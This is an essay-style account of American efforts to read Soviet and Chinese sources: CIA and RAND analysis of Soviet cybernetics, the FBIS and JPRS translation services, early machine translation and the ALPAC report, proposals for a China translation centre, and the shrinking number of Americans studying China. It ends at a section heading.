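The institute's first computer, a Ural-14B, was slow and unreliable. The institute had no building of its own, so it installed the machine in a local high school. Because the Ural was too weak to run their experiments alone, staff later connected it to a BESM-6 in Leningrad, forming the institute's first network.

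The figure of 350 centres is less impressive than it looks. Analysts had counted 240 at the end of 1964 and 350 a year later, but a footnote in the 1966 report explains that the difference covers centres "built or identified" during the year, so some of the growth may have come from better searching. The report also warned that the research was "at an early stage" and that American visitors thought most Soviet computer control was still at the planning stage or in limited use.

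Ford's warnings reached the president within weeks, so they got more use than most accurate intelligence does. Kennedy sensibly asked people who understood the technology to check them. Their other effects are less clear. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began to fund American AI generously in 1963, but J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the programme, had been arguing for interactive computing since at least 1960. Gerovitch does not show that fear of Soviet cybernetics led to the funding.

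### Proposals mistaken for policy

Gerovitch writes that CIA analysts "apparently confused Soviet cyberneticians' unbridled enthusiasm with actual government policy". The scientists who proposed the network did want it, and the analysts reported their proposals accurately. But Soviet officials doubted it would work, and many stood to lose power if computers took over economic decisions. They reviewed, revised and reorganised the plans until nothing was left of the larger reform.

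The analysts' one good piece of evidence was that the 1961 party programme, the most authoritative document the Soviet system could produce, endorsed cybernetics. The 1966 report treated this endorsement as a decision to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy. The programme did promise computers, but only in the general terms that party programmes used for many promises.

The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence used similar Soviet publications for both its sober AI study and its warnings about the network, so better Russian would not have corrected the mistake. The word "cybernetics" did cause some confusion, because Soviet scientists applied it to so many subjects that any new institute or journal could look like part of one enormous programme. The 1966 report listed six new cybernetics institutes, which roughly doubled the total, but at least two of them, in Yerevan and Baku,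 were reorganised computer centres.

Technical knowledge helped much more. Arrow saw without secret sources that collecting data is far easier than using it to run an economy. The CIA's AI study was better than its work on the network partly because analysts could judge an experiment from its published method and results, while the network had no results to judge.

Access would also have helped, and visits were possible. In the summer of 1960, the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum toured Soviet research institutes and discussed cybernetics and AI with leading scientists. Hosts usually show foreigners their best work, so Wiesner's champagne factory is useful evidence. But a visitor to one institute could not have learned whether the finance ministry would pay for a national network.

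The most serious gap was in the analysts' knowledge of institutions. They needed to ask who would pay for the network, who would run it and which ministries would have to give up control. The armed forces were building their own computer network, and in the mid-1960s the economists asked to share it. The Defence Ministry replied that it already received all the money it asked for and that, if they cooperated, neither side would get any. The 1966 report also gave an example of a real Soviet plan. In March 1965 V. D. Lebedev, a senior official of the national economic council, announced that 119 factories would receive computers during 1965 and 1966. The plan had a responsible official, a target and a deadline, and it was far smaller than the proposals for a national network.

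Ford's group also had an incentive to find a threat from Soviet cybernetics. Its job was to study that threat, so it would have had little to do if it had found little threat. Simon admitted that his own panel had felt the same temptation.

### RAND's journal

RAND followed Soviet computing with a much smaller team. In 1959, RAND's Willis Ware and Paul Armer joined six other American specialists on a two-week tour of the Soviet Union. Ware recalls in *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008) that RAND published the group's findings and then received funding to translate Soviet work on computers. In 1962 it hired Wade Holland, whose background was in Russian, not computing. Holland and Ware compiled a Russian-English dictionary of computer terms, and within three years a team of about four people was translating the material.

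The fullest account of their work is *What Did the Americans Know?* (2011), a conference paper that draws on an interview with Holland. The team collected daily newspapers, academic journals and books from Soviet publishers. At first they mainly wanted to find out who worked where, rather than how the machines worked. They used only open sources, partly to show the CIA that such material could be as good as intelligence from espionage. The team came to realise that some of the published material was deliberately false.

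*Soviet Cybernetics: Recent News Items* began publication in 1967 and became *Soviet Cybernetics Review* in 1969. It contained translations, short news items, biographies and commentary. Holland's index to the final volume (1974) lists people, organisations and machines separately, so a subscriber could look up everything the journal had printed about one institute that year.

Much of the news was bad:

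- McDonald and Holland (1969) carried an appeal from Soviet political economists for computers and services like those in capitalist countries, under foreign licences if necessary.
- Holland (1970) featured a leading Soviet expert's report on a five-year gap in programming, faults in computer design and repetitive research.
- Holland (1971) noted that the electrical engineering ministry had found only 27 per cent of the engineers it wanted and 40 per cent of the applied mathematicians.
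- Holland (1973) reported that a much-praised computer system at a television factory in Lvov needed more accounting staff than the factory had used before.

Complaints in the Soviet press deserve as much suspicion as boasts, because an expert who complains of a programming gap may be asking for a bigger budget. Holland's habit of printing the two side by side was therefore sensible. Holland (1972) introduced D. G. Zhimerin, a former minister under Stalin, as the new head of the national network project. Zhimerin announced plans for about 2,400 management information systems by 1975, but admitted that work was "proceeding weakly" at several hundred of the organisations responsible for design and research.

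From October 1968 the editors also explained the significance of the articles they translated. McDonald (1968) described a power struggle between central planners and the ministries that ran particular industries, and thought the ministries were gaining. One sign was that the ministry for higher education was planning its own national computer network. The CIA's reports on the state network had lacked this kind of political explanation. In 1971 Holland published an article on the lack of progress towards the state network.

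The comparison makes RAND look somewhat better than it should. RAND's journal started in 1967, when the economic reform was already in trouble, whereas Ford had been trying to judge a new programme. Its editors also made mistakes. In 1971 they listed an American CDC-7600 at a nuclear research institute as the fastest computer in the communist world. The next issue carried a denial from the manufacturer, which had no such machines outside the United States.

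The team noticed early that Soviet engineers were copying IBM. In June 1969 Holland published what he considered the first concrete evidence that new Soviet computers would run programs written for the IBM System/360, then the standard American range. The Soviet Union and its allies later developed a family of such machines, known as the Unified System or Ryad. In the last full issue of the team's periodical, Holland (1974) revealed that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision to copy IBM almost exactly ten years earlier. The official history dated the decision to December 1969.

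IBM had announced the System/360 only in April 1964, so the official may have been describing a hope and not yet a decision. The tip was right, though the machines were slow to arrive and little of the equipment on display at their official unveiling in May 1973 was working. Later analysis supports Holland's account. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, called the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's system. It was backward by Western and Japanese standards but still important to the Soviet economy.

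RAND began charging for the journal in March 1972, at $48 a year, or roughly $380 in 2026 dollars. Subscribers included large government institutions and libraries, and RAND screened them carefully. The subscriber records seem to have disappeared, so nobody can say whether the journal influenced policy. According to some stories, Soviet engineers read it to find out what their own colleagues were doing, which is plausible because Soviet computer centres rarely shared anything.

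The journal closed after its May-June 1974 issue. RAND's reliance on mainly military funding had become a problem for the project inside the organisation. There was also less distinctively Soviet work to report, because Soviet engineers were now copying American computers.

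## Government translation services, from Russian journals to Chinese sources

RAND tracked Soviet computing with a team of about four. Two government services translated foreign material on a far larger scale, on every subject from party politics to nuclear physics. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) monitored radio and news agencies, and later newspapers and television. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) translated books and articles requested by federal agencies. Both eventually sold much of their output to the public, so professors often worked from the same translations as the CIA.

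### Monitoring foreign broadcasts

President Franklin Roosevelt started the broadcast service in February 1941, with $150,000 to record and translate Axis propaganda. Its first analytical report, dated 6 December 1941, noted the "defiant, hostile tone" of Japanese radio, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. After the war the service passed to the CIA, which had orders to run it for the whole government. The service agreed to split coverage of the world with the BBC's monitors, according to Leetaru's *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008* (2010). The BBC concentrated on Central Asia and other parts of the Soviet Union, FBIS took East Asia and Latin America, and they shared the rest.

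Riddel (1992), then deputy director of FBIS, described how the service worked at the end of the Cold War. At 19 bureaus around the world, local employees listened to broadcasts, scanned newspapers and wrote summaries. American staff officers then chose which items to translate in full, based on what government agencies had said they wanted. At headquarters in Virginia, staff went through more than 3,000 newspapers and periodicals in nearly 60 languages and sent their selections to about 700 freelance translators.

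This avoided a lot of unnecessary work, but the selection could only be as good as the agencies' requests. Riddel said that Russian translations alone had met the demand until the Soviet Union broke up. Afterwards FBIS needed about a dozen languages. Agencies had apparently asked for little in Ukrainian, Georgian or Lithuanian, so the service, like the universities, had neglected languages other than Russian.

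FBIS could be extremely fast. In October 1962 President Kennedy learned from an FBIS account of a Radio Moscow broadcast that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, and he replied without waiting for the official text. FBIS analysts also anticipated China's invasion of Vietnam in February 1979 by showing that Beijing's warnings used language that had almost always been followed by Chinese military force, as it was against India in 1962. This analysis required good Chinese and a well-kept archive of earlier warnings.

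Riddel's third example is weaker. He said FBIS analysts had identified the policy change behind the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in May 1985, but the last troops left nearly four years later, after some of the heaviest fighting of the war. Riddel was promoting his service and chose the cases himself, so they show that its methods could work but not how often they did.

Other supporters of open sources have overstated their value. Leetaru writes that Admiral William Studeman, a deputy director of central intelligence, estimated in 1992 that open sources could meet more than 80 per cent of "many intelligence needs". Studeman's figure was about 80 per cent, and it applied only to intelligence on the environment.

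### Part-time translators

A group of federal agencies set up JPRS in March 1957, about six months before Sputnik. It belonged to the Commerce Department, though Indiana University Libraries says it acted as a unit of the CIA. Government analysts and scientists sent in items they wanted translated, and JPRS passed these to chemists, economists and other specialists who knew a foreign language and translated at home in their spare time. According to an appendix to the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), JPRS had about 4,000 translators under contract, of whom around 300 worked in a typical month.

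Agencies paid JPRS $16 per 1,000 words of English, or roughly $170 in 2026 dollars, whatever the source language. JPRS paid its translators $8 to $11 for simple newspaper articles but $20 for Chinese, so it lost money on Chinese and made up the loss on easier languages. It promised to translate 50 pages in 15 days.

JPRS produced 38,000 pages in its first 16 months and 273,449 in the 1964 fiscal year. Science and technology made up about 70 per cent of the early work but 35 per cent by 1964, as requests for political and economic material grew. JPRS had issued four million pages by the time it closed in the mid-1990s, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), 1957-1994*.

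At first only the agencies that had ordered a translation received it. By 1963 anyone could subscribe for a cent a page, as Lucas and Caldwell explained in *Joint Publications Research Service Translations* (1964), a guide for fellow librarians. A complete set cost about $2,700 a year, or $29,000 in 2026 dollars. The reports were printed on cheap paper that began to fall apart after two or three years. Libraries could buy them on tiny microprint cards instead, but these arrived eight months late. A rival microfilm edition had such complicated indexes that readers struggled to find anything.

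Scholars used the translations anyway, because they had few alternatives. Theodore Kyriak, whose company sold the microfilm, claimed that JPRS had produced over 90 per cent of scholarly translations into English in the social sciences between 1957 and 1961. Kyriak had a commercial interest in the claim, but the two librarians knew of many grateful letters from scholars, and few students could have read the Chinese or Arabic originals.

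### Translating whole journals

In 1954, only 189 of the 18,000 physicists on a national register, about 1 per cent, could read Russian adequately, while 45 per cent could read German. More than half of the physicists who answered a survey that year wanted entire journals translated instead of selected articles. With a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American Institute of Physics began publishing *Soviet Physics—JETP*, an English version of a leading Soviet journal, in late 1955. By 1960 the institute was publishing eight such journals, and the translations appeared five to seven months after the originals.

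Edward Tober, who managed production and distribution at the institute, reported in *Five Years of Translation Publishing* that citations of the Soviet journal in the American *Physical Review* rose nearly fivefold between 1956 and 1959. Sputnik probably accounts for some of the increase, because it made American scientists take Soviet research more seriously. But few of them could have read and cited the papers without translations.

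The Soviet journal then grew from about 1,500 pages a year to 4,500 by 1965, and the institute could not keep up. It turned to Consultants Bureau, a company that paid translators $4 per 1,000 words when the usual rate was $12. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017) explains that the rate attracted only people who worked fast enough to live on it. By 1968 the company was producing all of the institute's translated journals.

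Translating everything meant translating a lot of mediocre work. In 1962 researchers sent translated Soviet medical papers to referees at comparable American journals, who would have accepted 76 per cent of the papers on cancer, 31 per cent of those on physiology and 23 per cent of those on biophysics. An intelligence analyst might still read the weak biophysics papers that a working scientist might reasonably skip, because they help to show what a rival cannot yet do.

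### Six rules and 250 words

Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested in 1949 that a computer might translate Russian by treating it as English in code. On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated the idea in New York. An operator who didn't know the language typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English versions. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings.

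*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) traces how the rules translated a sentence about geometry. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", so its dictionary entry carried a code that sent the computer to the next entry, the ending *-a*. The computer used one code on that ending to choose "angle" and another to produce the word "of" and place it before the noun. After several more steps, the computer printed, "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

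The newspapers were impressed, and Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate texts on important subjects in several languages within three to five years. But the team had chosen the sentences and written the dictionary to fit them. A system can choose between meanings fairly easily when its dictionary lists only two for a word, but ordinary scientific articles contained thousands of words that were not in the dictionary at all.

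### The ALPAC report

Ten years later, the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, and they wanted to know what they were getting for their money. The whole government was spending about $13 million a year on translation of every kind. The agencies' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

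The committee printed four computer translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pig", which literally means "little sea pig", as "maritime piglets". Two others gave both possible meanings of *luk*, "onion" and "bow". In a separate test on physics texts, people who read unedited machine output were 21 per cent slower and understood 29 per cent less than people who read human translations.

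The Air Force therefore paid editors to correct its computer's output, which used up most of the savings.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words, mid-1960s | Approximate 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff translators | $40 | $420 |
| Air Force computer, with human editing | $36 | $380 |
| Outside contractors | $33 | $350 |
| JPRS | $16 | $170 |

The JPRS price is for English words and the others are for Russian words. Russian has no "a" or "the", so English versions usually run longer and the real price gap is a little smaller. JPRS was still much cheaper, and experts judged its translations better than the Air Force's. The Air Force system also took 109 days to deliver an average document.

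ALPAC found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Nine government-related information centres said a lack of translators had limited their work, but seven of them blamed a lack of authorised posts. The committee had not met any intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation. Some witnesses said the use of translations was "analyst-limited", meaning agencies had nobody available to read more of them.

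The committee also thought heavy users of Russian translations should consider learning to read the originals. Several studies had found that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in a familiar field in 200 hours or less, about five weeks of full-time study. A 1958 television course in technical Russian, made for an expected audience of about 250 scientists in upstate New York, drew more than 10,000 regular viewers. But government staff hardly used the short courses that the Defense Language Institute had designed for them. Learning to read chemistry papers, where the equations help, also doesn't necessarily prepare someone to read a *Pravda* editorial.

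ALPAC was right about the machines of its time, and machine translation attracted little interest for the next two decades. Hutchins (1996) points out that ALPAC considered only the US government's need to read Russian, so its conclusions did not cover other languages or users. Its argument about supply also had a weakness, because low demand did not prove that agencies had everything they needed. Agencies did not ask for translations from languages they were ignoring.

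### The end of public access

FBIS began selling its daily reports to the public in 1974, and by 1992 its publications went to about 12,000 addresses. In 1996 the CIA proposed to cut its funding by a quarter. Scholars campaigned against the cut, and in February 1997 the CIA backed down, as Barr reported in *Monitoring Service Spared in Latest Cuts* (1997). The CIA would not disclose the budget, according to The Washington Times, but The Washington Post's *Listening to the World* (1997) put the proposed cut at $18 million to $20 million. If that was a quarter of the budget, FBIS cost $72 million to $80 million a year, or about $150 million to $165 million in 2026 dollars.

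In 2005 the government turned FBIS into the Open Source Center, which by 2006 was reportedly translating over 30 million words a month. The public lost access to its news translations on 31 December 2013. A CIA spokesman said the delivery system was outdated and too expensive to replace, and that anyone could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. In *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*, the Federation of American Scientists regretted the loss of one of the few services that intelligence agencies provided directly to the public. In October 2015 the centre became the Open Source Enterprise, part of the CIA's new digital directorate, according to the Federation's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015). The CIA also closed its free *World Factbook* on 4 February 2026, which LLRX called anti-democratic in *The CIA World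 Factbook, the Access to Information Crisis* (2026).

Machine translation was already good enough in 2013 to give readers the gist of a news story, so the spokesman had a point. But it only helps people who have already found the right article. FBIS had staff who knew which local newspapers were worth reading, and an archive that let scholars compare a government's statements from one year to the next.

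Translations from Chinese were never a large part of the public service. Of the 4.4 million reports that FBIS released on disc between 1992 and 2004, 2.8 per cent came from Chinese-language sources, 8.5 per cent came from Russian ones, and 46 per cent were already in English. Some of the English reports must have come from Chinese state media, whose coverage for foreigners does not always match what they tell Chinese readers.

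### China's system for reading foreign science

China built a much larger service for reading other countries' research. Its main institute, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), was founded in 1956 and is now under the science ministry. Its planners borrowed from the Soviet Union, where a central institute summarised the world's scientific papers for Soviet researchers. In a sample, cited by ALPAC, of physics abstracts from the Soviet institute's journal, 63 per cent covered papers in English and 24 per cent covered papers in Russian.

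By the mid-1980s, China's scientific information system employed tens of thousands of people at several hundred institutes serving ministries, provinces and industries. The institutes collected foreign journals, patents, standards and conference papers, translated and abstracted them, and wrote reports on what other countries could do. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) now also helps run a national library service that buys foreign journals for researchers across the country, and it set up Wanfang, one of China's main databases of academic papers.

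The institute's original name used the word *qingbao*, which can mean "information" or "intelligence". In the 1990s ISTIC replaced it with *xinxi*, which means only "information". Americans will mistake ordinary libraries for spying operations if they always read *qingbao* as "intelligence", but the system does exist partly to help China catch up, which they will miss if they always read the word as "information".

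William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, who study China's system for collecting open sources, argue that China turns to these sources first, while American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. The comparison is fair, but Chinese engineers, many of whom could read English, needed foreign designs and methods they could use, while American officials mostly wanted to know a rival's capabilities and intentions. The size of the Chinese system also does not show how well it works, since a large staff can produce many reports that nobody reads.

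### Proposals for an American centre

Members of Congress have tried twice to create a public translation service for Chinese sources. In July 2021, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill to fund a service modelled on FBIS at $80 million a year for five years, according to Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China*. ProPublica's *Open Translation and Analysis Center Authorization Act* (2021) lists the bill's referral to a subcommittee that August as the last action.

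The second attempt was the U.S. Congress' *Open Translation Center Act* (2024), which would have worked as follows:

- **Sponsor:** The State Department would have been the main sponsor, and the bill encouraged it to bring in the CIA. The centre itself would have been an independent research organisation with federal funding.
- **Control:** A board of five outside experts would have run it. The secretary of state and the director of national intelligence would each have appointed two, and the head of the US Copyright Office one.
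- **Staffing:** The centre would have trained its own linguists and analysts, though the bill set no number.
- **Output:** Its staff would have translated documents, speeches and official journals, written profiles of leaders, explained important phrases and tracked how policies changed. Nearly all of this would have gone on a public website.
- **Cost:** Congress would have authorised $85 million for the first year and $80 million for each of the next four.

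Adjusted for inflation, that is about half of what FBIS seems to have cost in 1997, but FBIS covered the whole world, while the new centre would have started with China. The cost of training is harder to judge. Most of the Cold War services relied on specialists who had learned their languages elsewhere, but the new centre would have had to recruit from the shrinking number of Americans who study Chinese.

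Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican sponsor of the bill, argued in a statement from Rep. Joaquin Castro's office (2024) that Americans needed to be able to read their adversaries' documents. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Hannas and Chang have proposed a government centre to analyse foreign science and technology. A narrower bill, the *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), reached the Senate in August 2026, but it would require a report on China's AI power, not a permanent translation service.

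One reasonable objection to publishing translations is that it would prompt Beijing to close its sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that work by American think tanks had led Beijing to restrict foreign access to some Chinese databases. Around the time of the 2024 bill, the South China Morning Post's *Bill to set up US research centre translating open-source China materials* also described tighter limits on academic and corporate records.

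Most of the documents the centre would translate are much harder to hide. The State Council publishes a plan because thousands of local officials and companies have to follow it, and Beijing already assumes that Americans read it, so translating it reveals little. The greater danger comes from analysis that shows what can be learned by combining obscure records, such as company filings and military purchasing notices. The databases also closed when the US government had no public translation service, so going without one did not keep them open.

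The 2024 bill did not deal with this danger well, because it allowed the centre to withhold translations over copyright but had no clear exception for protecting a source. The older services simply restricted access. JPRS marked some reports for government use only, and FBIS kept most of its analysis inside the government for six months. A new centre could publish official documents at once and hold back work that depends on fragile sources.

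### What language models change

Language models have removed most of the problems that ALPAC described. A current model can translate 1,000 words into natural English in seconds for a few cents at most, compared with $170 in today's money at JPRS. An analyst no longer needs a translator to find out whether a Chinese article is worth reading.

The models' accuracy on the relevant Chinese material is harder to judge. The 2025 round of WMT, the best-known public competition in machine translation, tested translation from English into Chinese but not from Chinese into English. Its findings, subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", are based on material such as news and social media posts, not government plans or engineering papers.

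Technical papers are probably easier to translate than official documents. They use a limited vocabulary, and their equations, tables and code help a specialist notice a bad translation. Official documents offer few such checks. For example, *tongyong rengong zhineng* is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence". Luong disputes this translation, but it reads smoothly in English, so nothing warns the reader that it may be wrong. Human translators use it too, so replacing them with a model would not create or fix the problem.

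A reader who is suspicious of a phrase can also ask a model for the phrase's other meanings, or give it a thousand earlier documents and ask where the phrase appears. FBIS analysts needed years of reading to make that kind of comparison. But a reader who knows no Chinese is less likely to notice a suspicious phrase and can't easily check the model's answer.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) is sceptical of armies' hopes of replacing linguists with AI. In 2023, only three of the US Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met their target for language skills. But soldiers have to talk to people in dangerous places, whereas an analyst at a desk has time to check a document and ask a colleague.

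The 2024 bill took a sensible middle course, telling the centre to use AI for speed but banning it from publishing any translation it had not reviewed for accuracy. If people do the review, it becomes the slowest step. A reviewer who checked 10,000 words a day would get through about 200,000 a month, so the centre would need 150 reviewers to match the Open Source Center's 2006 output of 30 million words a month. It would still have to choose carefully what to publish. Models therefore reduce the need for people who produce routine translations much more than the need for people who can read Chinese.

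### "Strategic stability"

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, both governments said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability", but only the White House added the condition that it be "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Seth (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that China specialists studied the phrase "strategic stability" closely, especially in Chinese, for clues to Beijing's long-term aims.

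A translator could get every word of Beijing's statement right and still mislead an American official. In American arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first or to race to build more weapons. Xi has endorsed a broader meaning. In a joint statement signed in June 2016, he and Vladimir Putin complained that other countries treated the term as purely a matter of nuclear weapons, and argued that it should also cover political relations.

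If Beijing meant the phrase in the narrow sense in 2026, it points towards nuclear talks. If Beijing meant it in the broad sense, Chinese officials could later accuse Washington of breaking the understanding by selling arms to Taiwan or tightening controls on chips. To judge between the two, an analyst would have to compare the phrase with its earlier uses and with what China did afterwards, as FBIS did with the warnings to Vietnam. A language model could find those uses quickly, but the analyst would still have to decide whether a statement signed with Russia ten years earlier is a good guide to what Beijing wants from the United States.

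## American training in Chinese language and China studies today

Many of the Americans best able to judge what the Chinese government means by a phrase learned about China by living there after it reopened to foreign scholars in the late 1970s. They spent months or years interviewing officials, searching archives and visiting remote villages, as Chen (2026) recounts in the South China Morning Post. That generation is now retiring, and few younger Americans have had the same chance. In *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a working group from the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington non-profit, predicts a critical shortage of such specialists within a decade.

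### How many Americans study in China

Most published figures come from Open Doors, an annual survey of American universities by the Institute of International Education (IIE). It counts students who earn credit at their American university for study abroad, so it treats a three-week summer course the same as a full year and leaves out Americans who enrol directly for a degree in Beijing.

Rosie Levine and Rush Doshi write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (2026) that 15,000 Americans were studying in China a decade ago. That figure matches the Open Doors peak, which came slightly earlier, in 2011–12. The count had fallen below 12,000 by 2015–16 and stayed near that level until the pandemic, when it collapsed. It had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023–24, according to Ng's *Should young Americans study in China?* (2026), a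 report for The Straits Times. About a quarter of the fall since the peak therefore happened before Covid and before Washington suspended most of its programmes.

Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China from 2021 to 2025, said the number of American students in China hit a low of about 350 in 2022, according to USCET's *Working Group Report on America's China Talent Challenge launch*. Before leaving Beijing in January 2025, Burns asked embassy staff for a new count. They contacted Chinese universities and counted 1,104, the former diplomat Beatrice Camp writes in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*

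| Period | Americans studying in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Almost 15,000 | Open Doors: credit at an American university |
| 2018–19 | More than 11,600 | Open Doors |
| 2022 | About 350 | Burns |
| 2023–24 | 1,749 | Open Doors |
| By January 2025 | 1,104 | US embassy, from Chinese universities |
| 2026 | Fewer than 2,000 a year | USCET's estimate |

The embassy probably counted students enrolled at one time, whereas Open Doors counts everyone over a whole year, including those on summer courses. The embassy's lower figure therefore doesn't mean that numbers fell again after 2023–24. Even the Open Doors figure is only about 0.6 per cent of the Americans who studied abroad that year. Italy received about 25 times as many, judging by the totals in IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026).

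The 2,000 American students in China far outnumber the few dozen graduate students and young scholars whom the official exchanges sent to the Soviet Union each year during the Cold War. But the exchange participants usually stayed for a semester or a full academic year and did their own research, and many of the leading Soviet specialists came from that group. Most of the Americans now in China are undergraduates on short programmes, and USCET thinks the number of postgraduates has fallen even further than the total. A few hundred more doctoral students would do more for American expertise than a return to 11,000 students of every kind.

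Fewer Americans are learning Chinese at home too. The Modern Language Association's census counted about 61,000 enrolments in Chinese at American colleges in 2013 and about 46,000 in 2021, a drop of roughly a quarter. Enrolments in all foreign languages fell by about the same proportion, so much of the decline is probably unrelated to China. Many of these enrolments are in beginner courses, and most of the students will never read a government document in Chinese.

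Figures on government posts are scarcer and older. In 2017 the GAO reported that 23 per cent of the State Department's overseas posts with a language requirement had officers who did not meet it. That figure covers all languages, and the share for Chinese may be quite different.

### Which programmes have stopped

Federal grants used to pay for many of the longer stays in China. The table shows the position in late 2026.

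| Programme | Whom it serves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Graduate students, scholars and teachers | Ended for mainland China and Hong Kong in 2020; continues in Taiwan |
| Boren Awards | Students who agree to work for the government | Suspended for mainland China |
| Critical Language Scholarship | University students on intensive summer courses | Suspended for mainland China |
| National Security Language Initiative for Youth (NSLI-Y) | High school students | Suspended for mainland China |
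| Peace Corps | Volunteers, mainly English teachers in China's case | Ended in China in 2020 |
| Gilman scholarships | Undergraduates from poorer families | Ended for China in 2020 |
| Title VI centres and FLAS fellowships | Universities and language students, for every region | Heavily cut for every region |
| Defense Language Institute and Foreign Service Institute | Military linguists and diplomats | Still teach Chinese |

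President Trump ended the Fulbright exchange in July 2020, in an order responding to Beijing's tightening control of Hong Kong. Levine and Doshi say the risk of China detaining participants was part of the reason. They also point out the programme's usefulness. Its first American scholar in China, Derk Bodde, arrived in 1948 to translate a work of Chinese philosophy and ended up recording the Communist takeover of Beijing. China then closed to Americans for more than two decades, so nobody could have gone back to collect what he had seen.

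Levine and Doshi describe the Title VI centres and fellowships as "gutted" by cuts at the Department of Education. These cuts may do more lasting damage than the scholarship suspensions. Washington could restart a scholarship within a year or two, but to reopen a closed language programme, a university has to find new teachers and persuade a dean to pay for them.

The government's own schools meet only part of the need for China expertise. The Defense Language Institute in California gives military students 64 weeks of full-time Chinese, and the Foreign Service Institute gives diplomats about 88 weeks. Both schools train people the government has already hired and were not set up to produce scholars who can explain how a Chinese ministry works.

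Levine and Doshi hoped the summit of September 2026 would revive the suspended programmes. They wanted Xi Jinping to endorse Fulbright and others by name, so that China's security services would be reluctant to detain participants. Their precedent was the IREX exchanges with the Soviet Union, which Washington set up to give scholars some official protection. The leaders met in Washington on 24 September and set up new channels on trade and investment and a US-China dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Rao (2026), in *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance*, listed Beijing's promise of more student visas among the modest results. In October Ng still described all four main scholarship programmes as suspended.

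Xi has invited 100,000 young Americans to China over the next five years. He had invited 50,000 in 2023, and China reached that target by May 2026, two and a half years early, according to the state-run China Daily's *Xi extends invitation to 100,000 young Americans* (2026). This doesn't conflict with the figure of 1,749 students, because the 50,000 are visitors, and most of the trips that China subsidises last one to three weeks. These trips are mostly for high school and college students. On one, described in Xinhua's *Chinese initiative gives fresh momentum to China-U.S. youth exchanges* (2026), ten American and ten Chinese students sailed from Hong Kong to Shanghai and held a mock negotiation about mercury pollution. A trip like that might persuade someone to start learning Chinese, but it can't replace a year of study.

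### Why students stay away

Students worry that spending time in China will keep them out of government careers. USCET's working group found a widespread belief that it prevents people from getting a security clearance, the background check required for access to secret material. The belief is exaggerated, since study in China does not automatically disqualify anyone. But the checks can take longer for people who have lived there, and graduates who need an income may not be able to wait. Agencies told the group that these fears were making it harder to recruit people with experience of China, whom they badly need.

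The security officers' caution has some basis. Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. Glenn Duffie Shriver, who had studied in Shanghai, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied for a job at the CIA. He went to prison in 2011. The working group proposes warning students before they leave and giving them someone trustworthy to call in China, which seems more sensible than treating everyone who has studied there as a suspect.

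Detention is a much rarer danger but more frightening. By September 2026 the State Department had designated two American academics as wrongfully detained after they travelled to China for academic purposes. One of them, Min Zin, was on his way to a workshop when the authorities stopped him at an airport. He had not been seen for more than 100 days when Trump and Xi met, according to Times Higher Education's *Trump urged to raise detention of US scholar with Xi* (2026).

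The great majority of American students have no trouble, but the risk varies. Jean Oi, a Stanford political scientist in the working group, said at USCET's launch event that China restricts advanced researchers much more tightly than undergraduates. It also denies some scholars visas because of their subject. So the people whose work would be most useful to Washington face the most obstacles. Oi added that good research was still possible, especially in the provinces and for scholars with long-standing personal contacts. This is more encouraging for Oi's generation than for new doctoral students, who have no such contacts.

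American rules add to the problem. Some states have passed laws that severely limit dealings with China, and public universities in those states have cancelled study trips and stopped ordering Chinese books and datasets. A ban on datasets is particularly self-defeating because it keeps American scholars from studying China but doesn't stop Chinese scholars from studying the United States. Universities have also applied security rules designed for engineering laboratories to historians and political scientists. In August 2026 the University of North Carolina ended its study programme in China. Levine and Doshi blame new, unclear federal restrictions, which have led some universities to treat even ordinary undergraduate study as too risky.

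Some students have never considered studying in China. Josh Lipman, a public policy student at George Washington University, told Ng that China "just isn't really on people's radar". He had looked at Europe, Australia and Japan, and could not remember what programmes his university had in China. Lipman is only one student, but the fall in student numbers before 2020 suggests he isn't unusual. Restoring Fulbright would help people who already want to go but would probably do little to interest anyone else.

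### The Education Trust's study

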